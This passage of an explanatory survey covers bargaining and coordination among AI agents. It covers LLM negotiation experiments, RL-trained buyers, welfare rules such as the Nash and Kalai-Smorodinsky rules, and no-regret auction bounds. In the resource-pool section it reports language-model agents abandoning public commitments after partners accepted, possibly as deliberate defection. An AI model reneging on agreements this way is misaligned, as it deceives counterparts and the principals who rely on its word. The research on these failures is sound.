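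Zhang and colleagues also tested why some models did worse than a near-optimal reference policy. In some runs, they gave a model the exact probabilities of its partner's hidden characteristics, calculated from the partner's behaviour so far. This closed only 1 per cent of the gap for Claude Opus 4.7, whereas revealing the actual characteristics more than closed it. Poor inference therefore explains little of Claude's shortfall, which came mainly from choosing offers poorly under uncertainty. For GPT-4o-mini, 98 per cent of the gap remained even when it was told its partner's actual characteristics.

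*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured joint surplus in a chip-trading game. The researchers recruited 216 people to trade in groups of three. Games used two, three or four colours of chip, and each player started with ten chips of each colour. Green chips were worth $0.50 to everyone, and each player had a private valuation between $0.10 and $1.00 for every other colour. If one player valued a blue chip at $0.20 and another at $0.90, moving it from the first to the second created $0.70 of surplus. Over nine turns, the players proposed swaps that either of the others could accept. The researchers then gave the same chips and valuations to groups of language models and groups of purpose-built Bayesian programs.

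The Bayesian programs captured 74 to 80 per cent of the maximum joint surplus, people and GPT-4o captured 54 to 69 per cent, and Gemini 1.5 Pro captured 42 to 45 per cent. The maximum is what players could achieve if they knew all valuations and were not limited to nine turns, so even rational players would fall short of it.

The Bayesian programs are a more useful comparison for the language models because both had the same information. Each program proposed the swap with the best combination of personal gain and chance of acceptance, accepted every profitable offer, and ruled out valuations that didn't fit the others' responses. A more sophisticated player might refuse a small gain in the hope of a larger one, so their play isn't a full equilibrium. But the programs still reached 74 to 80 per cent despite the hidden information, so roughly 10 to 20 points of GPT-4o's loss were avoidable.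 Both language models date from May 2024, and current ones may do better.

Partners often refused the Bayesian programs' proposals because the programs asked for more chips than they offered. The language models tended to offer more than they requested, sometimes at a loss, and their partners usually accepted. The programs may have created more surplus because an agent that wants a large gain looks for the chips on which valuations differ most. GPT-4o also gave up chips early and then lacked the chips to make better trades later.

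In some settings, however, an accommodating agent helps the pair. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro et al., 2025) reports a competition in which 253 participants wrote prompts for agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini. The agents negotiated about 120,000 times over a chair, a lease and a job offer. According to MIT Sloan, the version published in 2026 covers more than 180,000 negotiations. Another model scored each prompt for how strongly it emphasised warmth, meaning friendliness and attention to the other side's needs.

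Warm agents reached agreement more often. In the lease and job negotiations, which had several issues to trade off, they also created more joint value and earned more for themselves. But when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned less than other agents and no longer created significantly more value. Their overall advantage therefore came from avoiding breakdowns. Dominant agents claimed more in the deals they made. These are correlations, and people who wrote warm prompts may also have written better prompts in other respects.

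An experiment in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* gives some evidence that conversation itself helps. When agents could exchange only numerical offers, the agreement rate fell from 98.9 to 96.4 per cent and efficiency before delay from 95.4 to 92.8 per cent.

### What training changes

Existing models that claim a larger share of the surplus don't always make fewer deals. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* describes a tournament of 15,000 negotiations between five models. OpenAI's o3 captured the largest share in both roles (47 per cent as a buyer and 77 per cent as a seller) and also had the highest rate of agreement. As a seller, it opened at about three times its cost and then made large concessions. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer, yet it had the smallest share (24 per cent) and the lowest rate of agreement (86 per cent).

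Pressure did harm when no worthwhile deal existed because the buyer valued the item less than the seller did. In those cases, GPT-4.1 sold to o3 at a loss 11.5 per cent of the time. Each such sale reduced joint surplus as well as the seller's payoff.

The same study trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, first by having them imitate transcripts of DeepSeek-R1 bargaining with itself. Imitation roughly doubled their share of the surplus in most conditions but usually made agreement rarer. In the most extreme case, Qwen3-14B's rate of agreement as a seller facing GPT-4.1 fell from 97.3 to 49.3 per cent.

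This left the pair worse off, and probably the seller too. Before imitation, the seller captured 39.4 per cent of the surplus in its deals, or about 38 per cent of the available surplus, counting failed negotiations as zero. Afterwards its share was at most about 68 per cent in any price range, so its average can't have been much above 34 per cent.

Reinforcement learning then reversed the change. After further training against GPT-4.1, the same seller reached agreement 99.0 per cent of the time but captured only 40.2 per cent of the surplus, almost exactly where it had started. This is likely because the reward was positive for a profitable deal but zero for both walking away and accepting a loss, so training encouraged the models to close deals and did little to discourage bad ones. Qwen3-8B's rate of agreeing to sales that could not benefit both sides fell from 4.0 to 0.5 per cent with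 imitation. After reinforcement learning, it returned to 4.0 per cent against GPT-4.1 and rose to 6.5 per cent against o3-mini, which the model had not met in training.

A different reward led to much harder bargaining. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters as a buyer. The buyer earned its share of the surplus for a deal, zero for walking away, and −1 for proposing a price above its budget, which also ended the negotiation. The seller was a copy of the original model that did not learn, and software blocked it from going below its cost.

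The buyer first learned to open with much lower offers. By about the twelfth training step these were so low that negotiations often broke down, and the agreement rate fell to its lowest point over the next eight steps. The buyer then raised its opening offers, and the rate recovered. Later it lowered them again without losing deals, because it had learned to keep the seller talking and make gradual concessions. In one test with a budget of $56, it opened at $10 and bought the item for $30. The untrained model had opened at $50 and then offered its whole budget.

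Whether the higher payoff cost agreements depended on the seller.

| Buyer | Payoff against the seller used in training | Agreement | Payoff against GPT-5.4 as seller | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3 | 0.01 | 73.4% | −0.27 | 60.5% |
| Trained Qwen3 | 0.77 | 92.0% | 0.41 | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.40 | 91.8% | 0.18 | 91.4% |

When the trained buyer faced the kind of seller it had trained with, it earned nearly twice as much as a GPT-5.4 buyer and reached agreement just as often. When it faced GPT-5.4 as the seller, it earned more than twice as much as a GPT-5.4 buyer but failed to reach agreement in a quarter of the cases where a deal was feasible. If the failed deals would have produced an average surplus, replacing the GPT-5.4 buyer with the trained one lowered joint surplus from about 91 to 75 per cent of the maximum. Under the same assumption, the buyer's principal gained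 about 23 percentage points of the maximum and the seller's principal lost about 39.

Training had improved both outcomes compared with the original Qwen model, so learning to claim more does not necessarily reduce agreement. The loss appeared when the trained buyer was compared with a more accommodating one, against a seller that resisted more than the one used in training. Neither study trained both sides at once. If both sides learned to bargain this hard, the seller would no longer give way as it did in Liu and colleagues' study, and some worthwhile trades would fail even if both sides eventually bargained perfectly.

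### Learning what price to post

A platform can avoid haggling by posting a price that both sides must take or leave. The price doesn't depend on anything they claim, so neither can gain by misstating its valuation. But a worthwhile trade won't happen if both valuations lie on the same side of the price. With valuations spread evenly from 0 to 1, the best fixed price is 1/2.

Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues analysed how quickly a platform can learn the best fixed price when it starts with no knowledge of the valuations and meets a new buyer and seller each round. If the valuations always come from the same distribution and the platform learns both after each round, its total loss over T rounds, compared with the best fixed price, grows in proportion to √T. Its average loss per round therefore shrinks towards zero.

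Learning is slower if the platform sees only whether each side accepts. When both accept a price of 0.5, their valuations could be 0.51 and 0.49 or 0.95 and 0.05, so the platform can't tell how much surplus the trade created. It has to use some rounds to estimate the surplus by trying other prices. The total loss grows in proportion to T^(2/3) if the two valuations are independent and neither distribution is too concentrated around particular values. At this rate, a thousand times as many rounds reduces the average loss per round about tenfold.

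If either condition fails, no learning rule that sees only whether the traders accept can guarantee that the average loss will fall to zero. The same is true if an adversary chooses the valuations, even if the platform sees them after every round. A platform that learns the best fixed price still loses the trades that price rules out. In the example with a price of 1/2, it would lose a quarter of the surplus, while two rational bargainers who submit sealed prices would lose 16 per cent.

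## Failure to agree on one of several efficient divisions

Two agents that know each other's payoffs exactly can still fail to reach an efficient outcome when there are several and each agent prefers a different one. Suppose two companies would both gain from a common data format, but each would gain more if the other did the converting. If each waits for the other to convert, neither gains.

### Bargaining problems and the rules for solving them

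A bargaining problem is a game with several Pareto-efficient equilibria that the agents rank differently. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) contrasts it with a pure coordination problem, such as choosing which side of the road to drive on, where the agents have to make the same choice but don't care which. It also differs from the prisoner's dilemma, where there is little doubt about which outcome counts as cooperation.

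In one example, two agents choose between B and S at the same time. If both choose B, the first agent gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose S, they get 2 each. If they choose differently, both get nothing. Either match is an equilibrium, because an agent that switches alone gets nothing. Both are also efficient, but the first agent prefers B and the second prefers S.

Economists have proposed several rules for choosing among efficient outcomes. Each is based on a welfare function, which scores outcomes by combining the agents' payoffs. The utilitarian rule maximises the total, so it selects B (5, compared with 4 for S). The egalitarian rule maximises the smaller of the two gains, so it selects S (2, compared with 1 for B).

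The Nash rule multiplies each agent's gain over having no agreement. B and S both give a product of 4 (4 × 1 and 2 × 2), but the agents can get a higher product by tossing a coin that both see. If the coin selects B with probability p and S otherwise, their average payoffs are 2 + 2p and 2 − p. The product is 4 + 2p − 2p², which is highest at p = 1/2, where the payoffs average 3 and 1.5 and the product is 4.5.

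The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could gain. The first agent could gain at most 4 and the second at most 2, and a fair coin gives each 75 per cent of its maximum. The last two rules therefore give the same result in this game, although they can differ in others.

| Rule | Choice in the example | Average payoffs | Unaffected by the scale of payoffs | Unaffected by irrelevant options | Better options never hurt anyone |
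|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | B | 4 and 1 | No | Yes | No |
| Egalitarian | S | 2 and 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nash | Fair coin | 3 and 1.5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Fair coin | 3 and 1.5 | Yes | No | Yes |

All four rules are reasonable, but none has all three properties. Multiplying the second agent's payoffs by three only rescales them, yet it would make the utilitarian rule select S (8 against 7). The egalitarian rule would switch to a lottery that selects B 80 per cent of the time and gives both agents 3.6. The last column covers what happens when an outcome improves. If matching on B gave the first agent only 2.5, the utilitarian rule would select S. Raising that payoff to 4 switches the choice to B and lowers the second agent's payoff from 2 to 1.

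Rules that treat the agents alike still exclude some outcomes. None would select payoffs of 1 and 11 over payoffs of 15 and 10, for example. In a symmetric game where matching choices pay either 3 and 2 or 2 and 3, using a fair coin to pick between the two outcomes satisfies every such rule. Serious disagreement over rules is therefore mainly a problem in asymmetric games.

Suppose the first agent follows the utilitarian rule and the second follows the egalitarian rule. The first chooses B, the second chooses S, and both get nothing. Agents can fail this way even when neither is selfish. If these two exchange rules, each tries to give the other its preferred outcome, and both still get nothing.

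Perfectly rational agents can also fail to coordinate. The game has a third equilibrium in which the first agent chooses B two thirds of the time and the second agent chooses it one third of the time. On average, they match in only four rounds out of nine and receive payoffs of 1.33 and 0.67. Each would do better by always accepting the other's preferred outcome. The total payoff under rational play therefore ranges from 2 to 5, and a mismatch alone isn't evidence of poor learning.

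### Reinforcement learners with different rules

Stastny and colleagues trained reinforcement learners with two methods designed to produce cooperation. In the first, a form of tit-for-tat, the agent learns one policy to maximise a given welfare function and another to punish a partner that stops cooperating. The second, LOLA, has no explicit welfare function. Each agent accounts for how its own behaviour will change what its partner learns.

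The researchers then compared how agents performed with partners they had trained with (self-play) and with partners trained separately (cross-play). In games with a single cooperative outcome, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents usually cooperated in cross-play too. In asymmetric bargaining problems, they did slightly worse in cross-play than in self-play when they had the same welfare function, and much worse when they had different ones. In the repeated game of B and S, agents from separate runs of the same training algorithm, LOLA, settled on different efficient outcomes and failed when paired with each other.

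In a second bargaining problem, agents can mistake disagreement for cheating. Two agents move around a grid collecting coins. Some coins require both agents and benefit one more than the other, while others can be collected alone. Collecting only the joint coins maximises the total benefit, but a rule that penalises inequality lets the agent that benefits less occasionally take a solo coin. The tit-for-tat agents sometimes classified this as defection and punished it.

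To address this, Stastny and colleagues gave an agent a set of acceptable welfare functions. The agent starts by using one of them. If its partner seems to be using another function in the set, the agent picks again at random from the set. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of the functions. In the repeated game, coordination then failed only when the two agents' sets had no function in common.

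In the coin game, a pair scores 1 if it does as well as possible by at least one of the rules. In one assignment of roles, a utilitarian agent scored 0.82 with a utilitarian partner, 0.12 with a partner that penalised inequality, and 0.69 with a partner that could follow either rule.

Switching rules recovers most of the loss because it can end a mismatch quickly. If two flexible agents detect a mismatch after one round and each picks again at random between two rules, they have an even chance of matching on each try. On average they waste one round, which is a small loss if they interact for twenty.

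### Why flexibility invites exploitation

A flexible agent that meets an inflexible one ends up with the inflexible agent's rule. The table shows the consequences for the principals in the game of B and S, ignoring the few rounds that flexible agents waste at the start. "Insists" means the agent accepts only its own preferred outcome.

| | Second agent is flexible | Second agent insists |
|---|---|---|
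| First agent is flexible | 3 and 1.5 | 2 and 2 |
| First agent insists | 4 and 1 | 0 and 0 |

Two flexible agents do as well on average as if they had tossed a fair coin. But if the second agent is flexible, the first principal can raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by deploying an agent that insists. Likewise, if the first agent is flexible, the second principal can raise its payoff from 1.5 to 2. Unless a binding contract prevents this, the choice of agent is itself a bargaining problem. In the equilibrium where both principals randomise, each deploys an insistent agent a third of the time, so the two agents clash in one case out of nine, and this loss occurs even if both principals are perfectly rational.

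*Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) reports the same pattern in simulations of a similar game. Two agents that kept choosing their own favourite option earned nothing against each other. But an agent of this kind got its preferred outcome against every learning agent, because the learner adapted to it.

Stastny and colleagues show that better training cannot entirely remove this trade-off. Suppose the second agent comes from a pair that plays the egalitarian equilibrium, but would let a utilitarian first agent earn more than 2. The first principal would then do better to deploy the utilitarian agent, so the egalitarian pair would not be in equilibrium. By the same reasoning, a first agent from a utilitarian equilibrium cannot let an egalitarian second agent earn more than 1. If neither agent is exploitable in this way, the first gets at most 2 and the second at most 1 when they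 meet, which is worse for both than the coin toss.

Testing an agent against copies of itself can hide how exploitable it is. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Gemini 3 Pro split the surplus almost equally with a copy of itself, but took 66.7 per cent of it as a buyer facing other developers' flagship models.

### Language models sharing a pool of resources

Language models can talk before they act, which should make it easier to settle on one outcome. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) tested this in 720 games between pairs drawn from Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash. Each game has four rounds. In every round, the two agents buy from a shared pool of three resources, such as wood, stone and gold, to complete private projects that need particular combinations. Each agent can send up to five messages before they place their orders simultaneously.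 If their combined orders for any resource exceed the supply, both get nothing that round.

The researchers measured conflict by dividing the largest possible joint reward by the sum of what each agent could earn with the pool to itself. This ratio is 1 when the agents' goals are fully compatible, and 0.5 at the strongest conflict in the study. Scenarios had several joint optima, which could favour either agent, so the scenarios with conflict are bargaining problems of the kind Stastny and colleagues describe.

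Yao and colleagues kept only scenarios that every model could solve alone with full information, so each model could do the arithmetic. The table shows how pairs of copies of the same model performed with and without communication.

| Conflict ratio | Joint reward with talk | Joint reward without talk | Void rounds with talk | Void rounds without talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (strong conflict) | 63.2% | 18.0% | 30.5% | 78.2% |
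| 0.8 | 75.3% | 29.0% | 18.8% | 67.0% |
| 1.0 (no conflict) | 87.2% | 56.8% | 8.8% | 38.5% |

Most of the loss under strong conflict came from void rounds. In the other rounds, pairs that talked earned about 91 per cent of the maximum. The 9 per cent shortfall may overstate the waste, because a division with a lower total might still be Pareto efficient when agents cannot transfer rewards to each other.

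Many void rounds followed an apparent agreement. A language-model judge found that an agent had abandoned a public commitment in 41.7 per cent of void rounds, compared with 17.1 per cent of all rounds. In some cases, an agent proposed a split and then worked out its order without referring to the proposal. In others, it noticed a more rewarding option after its partner had accepted. The loss in the first kind of case seems to come from how the model works, but the second kind might be deliberate defection, which rational agents could also attempt when agreements are not binding. Yao and colleagues do not separate the two.

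Other failures wasted resources without voiding the round. Agents asked for identical quantities of a resource in 12.5 per cent of rounds, and about half of these rounds fell short of the joint optimum. An equal split of wood is of little use if one agent's projects need wood and the other's need stone. Agents also anchored on early plans. When the scenario stayed the same after a reasonably good but suboptimal round, they repeated exactly the same orders 29.2 per cent of the time. Some accepted the first proposal before either side had explained what it needed.

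Resetting one agent's memory after each round also reduced the share of optimal rounds, by 7.7 percentage points for Qwen pairs and 6.3 for GPT-5 mini pairs. It did not reduce the share for Sonnet pairs, which used more of the available messages.

The joint optimum could favour either agent, so taking turns would have been a natural way to share the gains. But the agent with the higher reward changed in only 16.3 per cent of consecutive pairs of rounds, and the agents fully alternated over four rounds in 2.2 per cent of cases.

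To find out how much of the loss came from hidden information, Yao and colleagues ran another 120 games between Qwen and GPT-5 mini in which both agents could see each other's projects from the start. Joint reward rose from 79.6 to 85.3 per cent, which removed a little over a quarter of the shortfall. Wasteful equal splits fell from 5.0 to 1.7 per cent of rounds, presumably because the agents could see that their needs differed. However, abandoned commitments were almost as common as before, and anchoring doubled from 23.1 to 46.7 per cent, as the agents settled on a plan early and saw little reason to revisit it.

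This test may understate how much information helps. In a smaller test of 12 games that also revealed the agents' reward functions, 64.6 per cent of rounds were optimal, compared with 50.0 per cent in the main transparency test. More capable models may also do better. In *PieArena* (2026), GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, each negotiating with a copy of itself, created more joint surplus than pairs of people in the same negotiation.

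### Why mixed pairs can beat copies

Pairs of different models often did better than pairs of copies, which seems to contradict Stastny and colleagues' finding that cross-play is worse than self-play. The table shows Yao and colleagues' results under strong conflict.

| Pair | Joint reward | Void rounds | Jointly optimal rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini with a copy | 68.2% | 22.7% | 38.4% |
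| Sonnet 4.5 with a copy | 63.7% | 30.0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 with a copy | 56.8% | 38.8% | 32.5% |
| Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini | 79.8% | 10.6% | 34.4% |
| GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 | 74.0% | 16.9% | 31.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 and Sonnet 4.5 | 63.8% | 29.4% | 21.9% |

The best mixed pair had less than half as many void rounds as GPT-5 mini paired with a copy of itself, but it reached the joint optimum slightly less often. In rounds that were not void, all six pairs earned between 88 and 93 per cent of the maximum. Mixed pairs therefore did better because they avoided collisions, and there is no sign that they were better at finding the best division.

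A likely reason is that copies tend to make the same choice. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had copies of 13 models play one-shot games without communicating. The researchers scored each pair from −1 for the worst joint outcome to 1 for the best, with 0 for the worst symmetric equilibrium. Copies usually did well when they had to choose the same action. When they had to choose different actions, several of the smaller models scored below −0.5, because the copies had no information about which of them should take which action.

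The game of B and S presents both difficulties. Two copies will match if both reason "choose what is best for the group", but clash if both reason "choose my favourite". Sinishaw and colleagues' results for this type of game were accordingly mixed. GPT-5.6 Luna did clearly better than the equilibrium benchmark, while a small Gemma model scored −0.88.

Self-play also differs between the two studies. Stastny and colleagues' agents had trained together on the game, so each had adapted to its partner's convention. Copies of a language model have the same training but have not practised the game together. In cross-play, the reinforcement learners therefore lose a learned convention, while language models have no such convention to lose and can talk to a new partner. The results are compatible because they concern different sources of failure.

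Mixed pairs don't always have an advantage. When conflict was milder, GPT-5 mini earned less with Qwen than with a copy of itself (77.4 against 85.6 per cent at a ratio of 0.8), probably because Qwen was the weaker player. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) found that teams mixing a stronger and a weaker language model scored between teams made up of only the stronger model and teams made up of only the weaker one.

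### What agents do when told to be fair

The principals' instructions can strongly affect whether agents agree. In *Sharing the Road* (Zhou, Chen and Li, 2026), two copies of Gemma 3 12B bargain over road space, one on behalf of self-driving vehicles and the other on behalf of human drivers. In each round, both agents publicly claim a share, and they reach agreement once the claims add up to no more than the whole road. Each extra round reduces the value of the outcome by 10 per cent, and after five rounds without agreement the software divides the road in proportion to traffic.

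| Objectives | Agreement | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Both aggressive | 31.85% | 3.77 |
| Only the human drivers' agent is fair | 54.81% | 2.82 |
| Only the self-driving vehicles' agent is fair | 83.70% | 1.77 |
| Both fair | 99.26% | 1.10 |

Disagreement over which rule to follow was not the main cause of the aggressive agents' failures. When the two kinds of traffic were equally dense, an equal split was the obvious answer, yet aggressive pairs agreed in only one of 15 trials, compared with 42 of 120 when the densities differed. In one deadlock, the self-driving agent reduced its claim from 85 to 65 per cent over five rounds, while the other agent raised its claim from 30 to 50. The total stayed at 115 per cent throughout.

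Fair agents had the opposite problem and sometimes left part of the road unclaimed. About 73 per cent of agreements between fair agents used more than four fifths of the road, compared with 98 per cent of agreements between aggressive agents. Zhou and colleagues count agreements above this threshold as Pareto efficient, though strictly speaking any unused road is inefficient. Still, an immediate agreement that leaves a fifth of the road unused preserves 80 per cent of its value, compared with only about 66 per cent (0.9⁴) when the agents fail to agree.

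An instruction to be fair also doesn't specify what fairness means. In the trials in the table, both agents had information about traffic, including the fact that human drivers need larger gaps between vehicles. When only the human drivers' agent was told to be fair, removing this information raised the agreement rate from 54.81 to 70.37 per cent. Transcripts suggest that, when it had the information, this agent treated the need for larger gaps as a reason for a fair division to give it more. The experiment used the same small model for both agents, so the exact rates may not apply to other models.

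### Whether shared pretraining supplies a common rule

Language models learn from much the same books and websites, so they might share an idea of a reasonable division even if their developers never agreed on one. Affonso provides some support for this, finding that coordination rates across 25 models varied relatively little, from 62 to 85 per cent, while cooperation varied widely between developers. Affonso suggests that shared pretraining explains the similar coordination rates and that each company's later training explains the differences in cooperation. When different models faced each other in bargaining games, their average demands were between 32 and 51 per cent, so those of almost any two models were compatible.

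We can infer little about asymmetric problems from this evidence. When two sides are in the same position, every reasonable rule permits an equal division, so compatible demands don't show that the models share a rule. Similar coordination rates also don't show that the models favour the same conventions. For example, two populations of drivers might each coordinate perfectly even though one drives on the left and the other on the right.

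*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) reports a clash of this kind between models with identical goals. One agent sees a cat or a dog and can switch on a light to tell its partner which it is. Both agents score 10 if the partner guesses correctly and −10 if it guesses wrong. The first agent can instead remove a wall so that its partner sees the animal, which guarantees them 5. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used the light to mean "cat", while GPT-5.2 interpreted it as "dog", and each described its own convention as natural. Mixed pairs scored well below 5. If shared pretraining doesn't settle an arbitrary convention between agents with the same goal, it seems unlikely to settle every dispute between agents with different goals.

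Models also differ in how they weigh efficiency against equality. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested how 20 models distributed tasks among 12 recipients of unequal ability. Most favoured efficiency, which suggests some common ground, but their scores on a fairness scale where 1 means perfect equality ranged from 0.415 for GPT-5 to 0.637 for Kimi K2. Threats or offers of reward in the prompt could make their allocations more equal. The models had no stake in the outcome; if they did, each might favour whichever rule suits its principal.

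Asymmetry also makes a shared rule harder to apply. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), Gemini agents bid repeatedly for a shared resource, and their prompt explained how both could gain by bidding less. Agents in similar positions moved close to the outcome with the highest total payoff. In their written reasoning, they often appealed to fairness and assumed that the other agent's payoffs were like their own. When the agents' positions were very different, this assumption was wrong and they no longer reached that outcome.

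Shared pretraining probably makes it easy for agents to agree on equal splits and rules out some extreme demands. It seems much less likely to determine which of several defensible division rules an agent follows, since later training and the prompt can both change that.

Principals could instead agree on a rule in writing. Hayler and colleagues gave all their agents the same short statement of general principles for coordination, and the agents consistently chose the safe payoff of 5. Both agents in that game benefit equally from such a statement. In the game of B and S, a statement that favours the utilitarian rule is worth 4 to the first principal and 1 to the second, while one that favours the egalitarian rule is worth 2 to each. The principals would therefore have to bargain over the text, but they could do so before their agents meet.

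## Welfare guarantees for agents that learn with low regret

The first welfare theorem assumes that each agent picks the best option available to it. Trained agents may not, but if they interact many times, we can use a weaker condition, which is that each agent does about as well over the long run as it would have done by repeating any single action. Computer scientists have proved that in some games, including common types of auction, this condition guarantees a fixed share of the maximum welfare.

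### Regret

An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned on average by always taking the action that was best in hindsight. Suppose an agent bids every day for an item that it values at 100. The auction is first-price, so the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. The agent has one rival, which bids 60 on half of the days and 30 on the rest. If the agent always bids 70, it earns 30 a day. Always bidding 61 would have earned 39, and no other fixed whole-number bid does better, so its regret is 9. Bidding 61 on the days when the rival bid 60 and 31 on the rest would have earned 54, but regret is measured only against fixed bids.

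If the agent plays aₜ in round t and the others play bₜ, its regret after T rounds is

(1/T) · [maxₐ Σₜ u(a, bₜ) − Σₜ u(aₜ, bₜ)]

The others' actions bₜ are the same in both sums, so the comparison ignores how they might have reacted to a different action.

A no-regret learner is one whose average regret shrinks to zero or below as the rounds go on, whatever the other agents do. One such method, multiplicative weights, keeps a weight for every action. After each round it raises the weights of actions that would have earned more, then chooses the next action at random with probabilities proportional to the weights. *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2016) describes this and other simple algorithms that meet the condition. The learner doesn't need to know the other agents' payoffs, or even that it is playing a game.

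### Coarse correlated equilibrium

Low-regret agents may keep changing their actions forever and never reach a Nash equilibrium. But suppose we record what every agent did in each round and then pick a round at random. If no agent has regret, each does at least as well on average under this random draw as it would by committing to any fixed action before the draw. A probability distribution over joint actions with this property is called a coarse correlated equilibrium. As regret vanishes, the distribution of recorded play comes arbitrarily close to the set of these equilibria (Roughgarden 2015, *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*).

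In the game of B and S from the previous section, for example, two agents could alternate between matching on B and matching on S. The first agent then averages 3, compared with 2 if it had always chosen B, and the second averages 1.5, compared with 1 if it had always chosen S. Neither has regret, so alternating is a coarse correlated equilibrium. The equilibrium in which the two randomise separately, and fail to match more often than not, is also a coarse correlated equilibrium, so low regret guarantees a total of only 2 out of a possible 5.

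### A bound for first-price auctions

Auctions have a much better guarantee. Suppose the same bidders compete in a first-price auction every round, each with a fixed valuation, and let v be the highest valuation. Welfare in a round is the winner's valuation, which equals the bidders' total payoff plus the price the seller receives, so it is at most v.

The bidder with the highest valuation, v, could have bid v/2 in every round. In a round where the price was p, that bid would have earned at least v/2 − p. If it had won, it would have earned v/2. If it had lost, it would have earned zero, and somebody else must have bid at least v/2, so v/2 − p is zero or negative.

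If this bidder has no regret, its average payoff is at least v/2 minus the average price. Its payoff and the seller's revenue therefore add up to at least v/2. The other bidders could always have bid zero, so if they have no regret either, their average payoffs aren't negative. Average welfare is then at least v/2, half of the maximum. If the bidders have some regret, the guarantee falls by at most the sum of their regrets.

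If the valuations are 100 and 20, average welfare of at least 50 requires the first bidder to win at least three-eighths of the rounds. If they are 100 and 60, the bound doesn't restrict who wins, since welfare is at least 60 either way.

A better choice of hypothetical bid raises the bound to 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent. The bidder draws a bid x at random between 0 and (1 − 1/e)v, with probability density 1/(v − x), instead of bidding v/2. Winning with a bid of x earns v − x, which cancels the density, so every bid above p adds the same amount to the average payoff. That average is at least (1 − 1/e)v − p. The rest of the proof is unchanged, because an agent with no regret about any fixed bid also has no regret about a random mixture of bids.

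### Smoothness

Roughgarden showed that many known bounds on the price of anarchy have proofs of this form. The price of anarchy is welfare at the worst equilibrium divided by the best achievable welfare, so a value of 1 means that nothing is lost. (For games about costs, the convention is to divide the worst equilibrium's cost by the lowest possible cost, which gives figures above 1.)

Let s be any outcome and s* the best one. For each agent i, imagine that it alone switches to its part of the best outcome, sᵢ*, while the others keep doing what they do in s. The game is (λ, μ)-smooth if the payoffs πᵢ from these separate switches always satisfy

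Σᵢ πᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ) ≥ λ·W(s*) − μ·W(s)

where W is welfare. In other words, an agent's part of the best outcome has to remain reasonably rewarding even when the others aren't playing theirs.

At a Nash equilibrium s, no agent gains by switching, so W(s) is at least the left-hand side of the smoothness inequality. Rearranging gives W(s) ≥ λ/(1 + μ) · W(s*). The proof uses equilibrium only to show that agent i doesn't gain by switching to sᵢ*. Because sᵢ* is the same in every round, an agent with no regret satisfies this condition on average. The smoothness inequality holds for every outcome, so we can average it over all rounds and get the same bound for learners.

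For example, Roughgarden considers competing firms that choose where to build facilities. Here λ and μ are both 1, so equilibria and low-regret play reach at least half of the maximum welfare. For drivers choosing routes on roads where delay rises linearly with traffic, the total delay is at most 2.5 times the minimum.

A proof that relies on other facts about equilibrium doesn't carry over in this way. If the drivers choose between parallel roads, the total delay at an equilibrium where no driver randomises is at most 4/3 of the minimum. Roughgarden notes that no smoothness argument can prove this bound, because equilibria in which drivers randomise can be worse.

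Smoothness also extends to many items sold at once in separate first-price auctions. The 63 per cent bound still holds as long as no item is valuable only in combination with another. Agent A in the earlier example violates this condition because it needed two machines for one job. Roughgarden and colleagues explain that simple auctions have no good guarantee for arbitrary preferences of this kind.

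### How much of the loss comes from learning

Feldman, Lucier and Nisan (2016), in *Correlated and Coarse Equilibria of Single-Item Auctions*, recount that when valuations are fixed and every bidder knows them, the highest-value bidder wins in every Nash equilibrium of a first-price auction, so no welfare is lost. Any welfare that low-regret bidders lose in this setting therefore results from learning.

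One of their examples shows how such a loss can persist. Alice values the item at 1 and Bob values it at 2.

| Share of rounds | Alice's bid | Bob's bid | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Just above 0 | 0 | Alice |
| 2% | Just above 0.10 | 0.10 | Alice |
| 3% | Just below 0.50 | 0.50 | Bob |
| 11% | Just below 0.80 | 0.80 | Bob |
| 19% | Just below 0.90 | 0.90 | Bob |
| 63% | Just below 1.00 | 1.00 | Bob |

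Alice averages 0.038, and her best fixed bid would earn 0.037. Bob averages 1.016, and a fixed bid of 1 would earn him 1. Neither has regret, yet Alice wins 4 per cent of the time, which lowers welfare to 98 per cent of the maximum. Bob could do better by raising his bid only in the rounds where he bids 0 or 0.10. Ordinary regret does not count this gain because it compares his results only with those of fixed bids.

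The loss can be much larger in other examples. If some bidders bid above their own valuations, welfare under low-regret play can fall to the 63 per cent bound. Feldman and colleagues prove that if no bidder does this, welfare is at least 81 per cent of the maximum, and that no higher guarantee is possible. An operator can therefore improve the guarantee by blocking such bids with the same simple software that stops an agent from trading at a loss.

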